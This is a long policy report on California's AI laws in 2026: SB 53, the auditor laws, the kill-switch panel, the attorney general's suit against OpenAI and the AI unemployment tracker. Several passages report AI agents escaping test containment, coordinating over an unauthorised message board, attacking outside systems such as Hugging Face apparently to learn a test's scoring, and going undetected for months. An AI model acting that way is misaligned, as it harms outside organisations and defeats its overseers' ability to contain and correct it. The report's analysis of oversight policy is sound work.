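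California has less to threaten Anthropic with than the Pentagon had, because the Claude agreement doesn't commit any department to buy anything. California would also be asking for less. A company that fights hard over the military use of its models may still readily agree to explain how it prevents the creation of illegal images. The state probably had its best chance of getting an additional safeguard before it signed the agreement, while Anthropic still had something to win.

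Waiting for the recommendations would have delayed the discount by about a month, probably with little harm, since departments could already buy Claude in other ways. CDT could also have gone ahead on time and required Anthropic to complete any certification the state later adopted. Officials did not say whether the contract includes such a term. If it does not, and the contract comes up for extension in 2029, Becerra's administration will have to decide whether to insist on one.

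## The laws California applies to AI companies, and how the companies responded

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to switch off their models. In November 2026 he was promoting a plan that would let the state order developers to switch them off. In between, he signed a safety law and, ten weeks after the Claude agreement, two laws on auditing. Anthropic and OpenAI also changed their positions during this period.

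### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Under the California Legislature's text, before training such a model, a developer would have had to make sure it could promptly shut the model down completely and write a separate safety and security protocol. The Hill reported that the bill would also have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for harm, and that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had voiced concerns about it.

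According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk environment. The objection had some force, since a large model that drafts emails may do less damage than a small one that helps to run a power station. It looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their developers' test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. That danger came from what the models could do and how badly their developers had contained them, and had little to do with where customers might later use them.

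OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic never fully supported the bill. It first asked for amendments, and after the legislature made many of them, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then asked a group of AI researchers for advice. The group published its conclusions in June 2025, and Newsom's office promoted them in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025). On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which built on those conclusions.

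Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each company writes its own framework and no official has to approve it, so a company could comply fully while promising little. All frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

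SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, a death or injury after the developer loses control of one, and damage from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer whose agents broke out of a cybersecurity test without injuring anyone could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

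The California Legislature barred developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act.

The attorney general enforces SB 53 by seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. For a company just over the revenue threshold, one maximum fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The same fine would be trivial for Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The law probably has more effect through publicity, because journalists, customers and opposing lawyers can compare a company's conduct with its published promises.

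SB 53 also gives CDT a role in regulating Anthropic. CDT must recommend updates to the law each year, according to the signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025). The legislature need not follow its advice, but the officials who advise on whether to toughen the rules for frontier developers work in the same department as those who buy from Anthropic.

A stronger version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030, to check that they followed their own safety protocols. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. On shutdowns, the July version would have required only disclosure. *SB 53*, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that developers would not have had to maintain the technical ability to switch a model off. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco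 Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised SB 53 for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates", and Anthropic said the bill made official what many companies already did voluntarily. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Anthropic's support came more than two months before CDT opened its competition for AI tools, so the Claude contract can't explain it, though the company may have hoped for general goodwill.

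### AB 1405 and SB 813 create auditors but no duty to hire them

Legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, but California took them up again in a different form in 2026. Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covered the two bills together.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

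SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess the safety of AI models. The Government Operations Agency must set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and convene working groups to identify safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

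Neither law requires Anthropic, OpenAI or any other frontier developer to hire an auditor. Similarly, a state could license accountants without requiring companies to have their accounts audited. Licensing would still be of some use, because customers and insurers could ask for an audit, and a later law could require one.

The legislature had a practical reason to start with the auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several bills, including SB 53, from which legislators removed auditing requirements. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards and resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. This was generous to the opponents, because business groups also objected when legislators proposed such rules. The California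 Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

The Chamber had a better argument about who should set the standards. The June version of SB 813 gave the job to a seven-member commission with seats for AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, which can draw on more staff.

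But this change also brought oversight and purchasing under one agency. The Government Operations Agency will decide which organisations are fit to examine Anthropic's models, while CDT, one of its departments, runs the contract for buying them. A commission with a seat for the attorney general would have kept these roles further apart.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two bills, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, Axios, 2026). OpenAI, which had only just changed its position, announced its support in a blog post on the day Newsom signed the bills. In the same post, it asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

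Anthropic had moved earlier and further. In March 2024 it predicted that third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement for widely deployed models, but said nobody yet knew what standards would be appropriate. In June 2026, the month of the Claude agreement, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted regulators to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

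Anthropic published a proposed framework alongside the essay. Developers would regularly bring in an evaluator with no financial interest in them, and show it their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and could openly disagree with the developer. As written, the framework would have required much more than California enacted three months later.

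### The September safety order

Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom decided they were too slow. In Executive Order N-9-26, dated 18 September, he told the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete the first stage of the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months ahead of the legal deadline.

He gave his reasons in the order's preamble. People had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents had worked together to defeat their developers' security and hack other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. Kuang reported that the agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and Amodei had called for a slowdown in development.

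Newsom asked the agency to work with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts on possible changes to state law, and gave them until 16 November. They had to consider four measures:

- placing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
- independent checks of the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
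- a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover loss of control, including the recent cases

The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom also raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

### What the expert panel recommended in November

Newsom chose four advisers: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the federal AI safety institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies the regulation of AI; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with their advice, and Newsom released it on 18 November with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even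 stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. The table compares them with the law already on the books.

| Subject | Enacted law | Recommendation of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes and follows its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside audits | Rules for auditors, but no duty on frontier developers to hire one | Mandatory independent checks during training, development and deployment |
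| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report most within 48 hours |
| Imminent danger | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| AI that builds AI | No limit | State power to impose a cap |
| Shutdown | No duty to maintain the ability | Developers demonstrate the ability, and the state can order its use |

The panel wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise. Independence is hard to maintain because only a few companies train frontier models, and an auditor that offends one of them may lose much of its work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel therefore suggested that lawmakers consider having state officials assign auditors to companies,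 according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters report.

That is only a suggestion. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the panel had left the legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them. He found this encouraging, but those two decisions will largely determine how independent the auditors are. If Anthropic can choose among three licensed auditors, each has a reason to be the easiest to work with. Having the state assign auditors would remove that reason, but officials would need to understand the work well enough to match auditors to models.

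The shorter deadline for reporting incidents would involve the state sooner, while an attack might still be under way. It would not help with incidents the developer had not noticed, and Newsom's September order mentions agents that went undetected for months. Auditors working inside the laboratories might help detect such incidents. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom may know about problems that current staff are reluctant to report.

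The panel also recommended that a company count as a large developer under SB 53 if it spends heavily on AI research. The law uses revenue to identify large developers, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would not have the heaviest duties.

The boldest recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own more capable successor without human input. The panel would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and would let the state cap the practice. This power is weaker than a ban, though Bullock joked that the state was "BANNING" it. The hard part will be defining what to limit, because engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments, and a legislator would have to say how much of that help is too much. A cap on computing power would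 be easier to check than a cap on autonomy, but companies might respond by classifying more of their work as something else.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the conversation forward on matters such as independent evaluation. His statement did not endorse caps or state shutdown orders. Cuéllar also knows the subject from the state's side because he helped lead the group whose 2025 report preceded SB 53. Curi linked to an early September Reuters report that OpenAI had told lawmakers it was building automated shutdown capabilities, but that doesn't mean the company accepts that a state official may order it to use them.

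### How shutdown authority would work

The panel envisioned several layers of intervention and rejected a simple on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

Developers would be responsible for the first layer. They would write plans for containing a dangerous model, have outsiders verify the plans, and show that they could shut the model down. If an incident occurred, the developer would report it and try to contain it. The state could then require corrective action, a power that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project particularly praised. An emergency shutdown order would be for cases where the company refused to act.

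A developer could often carry out such an order quickly. Anthropic, for example, can cut off access to Claude because the model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. It would be much harder to stop an agent running on a system it had broken into, or a model that its developer had already released for public download. The panel's demand for tested containment plans may therefore matter more than the order itself, which would come late.

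An order to shut down Claude would also affect California as a customer, since employees at the Department of Motor Vehicles and the state's security staff could lose a tool they use. Officials would have to accept that disruption when deciding whether the danger was serious enough to justify the order. Departments could reduce the disruption by keeping a second supplier ready, or by using Poppy, the state's own assistant, to switch to another company's model.

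A bill would need to settle who may give the order, what evidence that person needs, how long the order lasts and how a company can appeal. If the state could act quickly with weak safeguards, a false alarm could seriously damage a company. But requiring a judge to approve every order after a full hearing would delay action so much that the power would be practically useless.

### Whether California is "aligned" with the companies

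In September, Curi described California as largely "aligned" with the laboratories it regulates. Her evidence was that both companies had endorsed the auditing bills and that Newsom's interest in a kill switch matched work the laboratories were already doing. Her description is accurate, but it leaves open whether the state had moved towards the laboratories' positions or they had moved towards the state's.

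One reading is that California wrote rules mild enough for the companies to accept. SB 53 fits this reading well because legislators removed the audits, the law did not require a shutdown capability, and Anthropic said it formalised what companies were already doing. The auditing laws fit even better because they put no new duty on the companies that endorsed them. Supporting such a law requires very little of a developer and makes it look responsible.

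The other reading is that the companies began to support the rules once they could no longer stop them. OpenAI fits this reading fairly well. It opposed SB 1047, declined to endorse SB 53, and announced its support for AB 1405 and SB 813 on the day they became law, while the public was alarmed about its agents. The Senate had already passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. However, OpenAI could still have asked Newsom to veto the bills, as he had vetoed an AI safety bill before.

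Neither reading explains Anthropic very well, because it has supported stricter rules than California imposed on it. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, after legislators had dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 and while SB 813 offered only a voluntary scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported an Illinois bill that requires large developers to pay for independent audits every year. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill requiring independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

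*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a November statement in which a group of researchers and technologists accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A company can gain from strict rules if it already meets them and its rivals do not, or if smaller firms cannot afford to comply. SB 53 exempts firms below a revenue threshold from its heaviest duties, which weakens the second argument in California. The first is harder to dismiss, and it could be true even if Amodei believed what he wrote.

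The enacted laws better support the first reading, that California has so far asked frontier developers for little that the leading companies were unwilling to give. The November recommendations will be a much better test, because some of them would cost the companies money or reduce their control. Anthropic proposed that developers hire their own evaluators, and it would lose that choice if the state assigned them. A cap on AI-led research would also affect Anthropic directly. Hashim and his co-authors described a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated the company's own development. If Anthropic supports a bill with both provisions, it will be hard to argue that it backs only regulation that suits it.

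### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

Two days before Newsom published the panel's recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under existing law over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place, and he wants to hold the company legally responsible for attacks its agents carried out. The Los Angeles Times reported that he called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

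The breach took place in July 2026, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Bonta will have to prove his own account in court.

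In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The case may depend partly on whether a company is responsible for such actions. OpenAI might argue that it isn't, because nobody told the agents to take them. Bonta can reply that OpenAI built the agents, chose to test their hacking skills and was responsible for containing them, much as a laboratory is responsible for an infection that escapes from it. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the escape is a harder question, and the answer will depend heavily on what it knew about earlier incidents.

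The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court had ruled on the allegations. Bonta did not need the September laws or the panel's recommendations to bring it. His suit also shows that California will sue a leading AI company while its departments use AI. It is only limited evidence about the state as a customer, because Bonta does not buy the software and the new statewide agreement is with Anthropic. Anthropic's agents had also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, though the Hugging Face breach gave Bonta an unusually large and well-documented case.

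### What Becerra has promised

Newsom has little time left to turn the recommendations into law, so the safety plan will fall mostly to Becerra. Newsom signed dozens of other technology bills in September, including the workplace protections announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

Becerra welcomed the plan as a "starting point". He said that California had the country's first frontier safety law but not yet the strongest, and that trust had to come from verification, not "pinky promises". He said he would move quickly with the legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

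His list leaves out the cap on self-improving AI, the proposal most likely to constrain the companies' research. He may still support it, since he also said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence required it. He did not say whether the state should choose the auditors. The list was still a firm commitment for a politician known for caution, and companies and campaigners will be able to hold him to it.

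Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento, so in the first days of the month there was no bill to carry out the plan. Hashim and his co-authors thought it very possible that the legislature would pass something like the plan early in 2027. A bill passed then would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

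Because of that delay, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Some of the people Hashim and his co-authors follow expect AI to be able to build its own successors as early as the summer of 2027. If they are right, a cap that began in January 2028 would take effect about six months too late.

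## Counting AI job losses while giving AI to state workers

Legislators wrote SB 53 and the auditing laws to prevent disasters. On jobs, Newsom began by ordering research. In *Executive Order N-6-26*, signed on 21 May 2026, he told state agencies to write a long list of studies and build only one thing, a dashboard of AI's effects on employment. Less than six weeks later, he was offering the same agencies Claude at half price.

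### What Newsom ordered in May

Most of the tasks had deadlines, some of them counted in days from the signing.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Review research on AI and jobs, including early signs of disruption | Labor and Workforce Development Agency, with the state's business and finance offices |
| 19 August | Launch the dashboard | Employment Development Department (EDD) |
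| 15 October | Review how union contracts deal with AI, and whether training programmes suit growing industries | Labor and Workforce Development Agency |
| 15 October | Suggest ways to steer AI towards public benefit | Government Operations Agency |
| 17 November | Recommend changes to the law on layoff notices | Labor and Workforce Development Agency |
| 17 November | Review severance, payment in company stock and subsidised jobs for displaced workers | Labor and Workforce Development Agency |

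EDD launched the dashboard on 25 June, 55 days early. This appears to be the only task on the list with a public result. For most of the others, Newsom asked agencies to report to him and did not tell them to publish the reports, so some may exist without the public knowing. On 30 September, seven weeks before the advice on layoff notices was due, he signed a bill adding AI to the notices, which employers must already give before large layoffs.

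The Government Operations Agency, which oversees CDT, the department buying Claude, had the task most likely to cost AI companies money. Newsom told it to consider "voluntary or mandatory programs" that would direct part of the companies' revenue to useful projects the market would not fund. The agency only had to offer options, though, and a mandatory charge would almost certainly need the legislature's approval.

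In the same order that prepared for AI job losses, Newsom also told the state's business office to help small companies adopt AI. The state gave the California Workforce Association nearly $750,000 to write an AI strategy for 45 local workforce boards, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). That is less than $17,000 per board, which is enough to write a plan but not to pay for much retraining.

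### From an unemployment claim to an exposure score

The dashboard counts initial claims for unemployment insurance, which pays eligible laid-off workers up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. According to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, these include first applications and claims that people reopen after working again for a time. Each claimant picks an occupation from a list, and nobody verifies the choice. Researchers then assign the occupation an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or already does.

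Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) used two such scores in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. A team of OpenAI and academic researchers created the first, called potential exposure. They assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task gets 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not do this either way. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

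In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues give the simplified example of a casino cashier with three equally important tasks. Recording sales scores 1, executing sales (which can mean handing over chips) scores 0.5, and logging phone calls scores 0. The cashier's exposure is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

The second score, observed exposure, comes from Anthropic. It measures the share of Claude conversations in December 2024 and January 2025 that involved an occupation's tasks. The two scores can differ widely. Proofreaders and computer programmers both have potential scores near or above 95%, but the observed score for programmers is about 150 times higher than for proofreaders.

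A claim counts as highly exposed if its score is in the top quarter, which includes claims from software developers and customer service representatives. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter. The researchers compare trends in claims from the high, middle and low groups before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their charts leave out the worst of the pandemic, from March 2020 to January 2022.

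The scores are rough because EDD records occupations in broad categories, so Hyman and colleagues had to average the scores of the detailed occupations in each one. One category combines bookkeepers, with a potential score of 0.80, and stock clerks, with 0.18. Its average of 0.53 is above the cut-off of 0.49, so the dashboard counts a stock clerk in that category as highly exposed.

### What the claims have shown so far

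Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge. Claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, an increase the researchers did not consider statistically significant.

Among people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations, however, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still 23% above the November 2022 level. Similar claims in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Claims also rose in two industries with many technology workers, professional services and information, though claims in information had returned to earlier levels by the summer of 2026, according to the California Center for Population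 Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026).

Semafor wrote that the state had found "rising" claims among highly exposed workers, but "elevated" would have been more accurate because claims among the graduates had peaked three years earlier.

The monthly updates since then have contained little of note, which is good news for workers. The table shows three-month averages of claims from highly exposed occupations, taken from the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

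| Data for | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| July | 52,300 to 52,800 (up 1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (up 3.1%) |
| August | 52,800 to 52,200 (down 1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (down 1.0%) |
| September, not seasonally adjusted | 52,200 to 49,900 (down 4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (down 9.1%) |
| October, seasonally adjusted | 50,500 to 49,800 (down 1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (down 2.0%) |

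After adjusting for the time of year, the Policy Lab reported a modest increase in September, compared with a large drop in the unadjusted figures. It judged all four months to be within the range of recent fluctuations.

### Why a claim does not reveal its cause

An unemployment claim can show that someone lost a job in an occupation where AI could do some of the work, but not whether the employer had bought any AI. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that no existing dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss.

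The timing is a good reason for doubt. The graduates' claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were reversing their rapid pandemic hiring and interest rates were high. Hyman and colleagues think those conditions probably explain the initial rise. They find it harder to explain why claims stayed high into 2026, and at one point they write that the Bay Area pattern "indicates" AI played a role, which goes further than their evidence allows. They also found that average exposure among Bay Area claimants started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release, so something else was already pushing it up.

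The dashboard counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each occupation. If California had many more software developers in 2026 than in 2019, more of them would file claims even if each developer's risk of losing a job had stayed the same. The appendix compares high-exposure groups with others month by month, but because it has only one figure per group per month, the researchers could not calculate the usual margins of error. They call the comparison purely descriptive.

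Hyman and colleagues tested whether the tracker would detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had announced layoffs they attributed to AI. Claims from those employers had been about 100 a week and jumped sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a large layoff quickly, but the test relied on companies' own explanations for the cuts, and executives may prefer to attribute them to new technology rather than admit they hired too many people.

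The dashboard misses some people. A graduate who can't find a first job has no job loss to file a claim for. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI usually can't claim either, since self-employed workers do not normally qualify for unemployment benefits. Young employees often have not worked long enough to qualify, and the dashboard's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and noisy, though the downloadable data includes them. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the early warning system could miss most of the harm.

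### Scores supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic

Newsom's order allowed EDD to consult AI laboratories that had published data on employment. EDD had little need to, because the Policy Lab could take both scores from published research. California's dashboard therefore relies on measures from two companies the state regulates. OpenAI researchers helped design the potential score, and ChatGPT settled disagreements between the human raters. Anthropic designed the observed score using records of its customers' conversations.

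Neither company can change the number of people who file for benefits. The Policy Lab named its funders, which include the Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan foundations but no AI company. But which claims count as exposed depends on the score used. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30% of claims in 2023–2025 by the potential score and 38% by Anthropic's.

It is hard to guess which way a company would want to bias its score, because high exposure makes its product look powerful while low exposure may calm legislators. Anthropic's score depends on who uses Claude. Programmers use it heavily, so their work scores high, and an occupation whose members prefer a rival product may look less exposed than it is. Outside researchers also have to trust Anthropic's count of the conversations.

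Hyman and colleagues repeated their statewide analysis with a newer Anthropic score, published in March 2026, and again found no break in the trend. The newer score addresses the concern that the original data were out of date, but it still comes from a company that sells AI. The state could add a score from researchers with no stake in selling AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) mentions academic scores built from patents and from tests of AI's abilities. A third score would be useful because the existing ones often disagree.

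The Claude purchase could eventually affect the dashboard too. Anthropic's March update includes data on how organisations use Claude. If the Policy Lab adopted a later version and Anthropic's data included state employees' conversations, heavy use by those employees could raise the exposure scores of the clerical jobs they do.

### The Ramp and Revelio study

Kharazian and colleagues also carried out the study that Semafor contrasted with the dashboard. They linked Ramp's records of payments to AI vendors with Revelio's headcounts, which come from online professional profiles. The sample covered 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They classed the top third of adopters by spending per employee as "high-intensity". These firms spent an average of about $34 per employee per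 month, while the other adopters averaged less than $3.

The researchers compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted AI later, because adopters were already growing faster than firms that never bought it, which would have made a comparison with those firms misleading. Over two years, headcount at heavy adopters was an estimated 10.2% higher than it would have been without adoption, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Light adopters showed no detectable change.

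The heavy adopters were a small, unusual group of 1,664 firms. They averaged 27 employees when they adopted, so the headline result concerns firms that together employed about 44,000 people. When the researchers split the sample by sector, the gain was statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies. The heavy adopters' headcount also differed detectably from the comparison group's in three of the eleven pre-adoption months tested. A start-up that has just raised money may well buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months, and the study can't fully separate the effect of AI on hiring from the effect of new funding.

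Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* advises readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI. The advice is reasonable, but a study of firms with 27 employees is weak evidence about the large companies that make such announcements. A later study by Gusto, the payroll provider, found that small businesses using AI increased headcount by about 7% more than other firms in the first year, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). This is further evidence that small adopters are growing, though growing businesses may also be quicker to try new software.

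The findings conflict less than they seem to. Kharazian and colleagues measured net headcount at firms that bought AI, while the dashboard counts people who lose jobs at any covered employer. If a company dismisses ten customer service workers and hires twenty salespeople, its headcount rises by ten, but California may receive ten claims. A growing firm that bought AI could also take customers from a rival that then lays people off. The dashboard also showed no broad rise in claims, which is roughly consistent with the study's finding of no broad fall in employment.

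The evidence on young workers is harder to reconcile. Kharazian and colleagues cite a payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release. Small firms that spend heavily on AI could be hiring beginners while larger employers turn them away. Most young job-seekers would then be worse off, because larger employers have far more jobs. California's dashboard can't show whether this is happening, because it measures layoffs and covers young workers poorly.

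### Newsom's promise to state employees

When Newsom announced the Claude agreement, he promised that AI would assist state employees and not replace them. No binding rule appears to back the promise. Employees cannot enforce a governor's statement, and Becerra could drop the policy without repealing anything. Employees cannot enforce the May order either, because it ends with the same disclaimer of enforceable rights as the March order.

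Union contracts are probably better protection. Newsom noted in the order's preamble that they often provide for consultation, consent and compensation when an employer adopts new technology. A department that ignored such a clause could face a formal grievance, whatever the governor had promised. How much a contract protects a particular worker depends on its wording, and a duty to consult the union is much weaker than a duty to keep the job.

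A department could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If an analyst retires and colleagues handle the work with Claude, the department may leave the post empty. Officials could say they had kept the promise because they had not replaced a named person with software. No one would file a claim either, so the state's own dashboard would not show these job losses.

Among the 20 industries in the data, public administration has the sixth-highest share of claims from highly exposed occupations by the potential score, and the third-highest by Anthropic's score. But the category is too broad to isolate state employees, and the industry figures in the June report stop in the second quarter of 2025, a year before the Claude agreement. The state could provide a simpler check by publishing the number of filled and vacant posts in each department that buys Claude, before and after the purchase.

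State workers' unions do not appear to have taken a public position on the Claude agreement. Employees may see little threat in a tool that drafts memos, or their unions may have raised concerns privately in bargaining. Organised labour's public campaign on AI in 2026 was about legislation.

### The unions' eight bills

Union leaders had pressed Newsom since February to sign eight AI bills and warned that his decisions would affect their support for a presidential run. He had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, the previous October. On the evening of 30 September, the last day for decisions, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that Newsom had signed some of the eight. One union said he had vetoed another, and he had passed over two that would have protected health care workers. By the next morning CalMatters had updated the story and retitled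 it *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, which suggests that at least five of the eight became law.

Four of the laws he signed deal directly with the workplace, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026):

- SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers.
- SB 951 requires employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI or automation has wholly or substantially caused the job losses.
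- AB 1883 restricts surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions or collects data from the nervous system.
- AB 1331 generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

Newsom said AI should not expand opportunity "at the expense of workers and families". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised all four laws in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the two Senate bills over compliance costs and possible penalties.

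SB 947 is a narrower version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed. SB 7 would also have banned firing people based solely on an automated system's output. Newsom said he shared its author's concerns but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that he objected in particular to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even routine digital tools. The bill would have required employers to give written notice to employees and job applicants before using an automated system to make any employment-related decision, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

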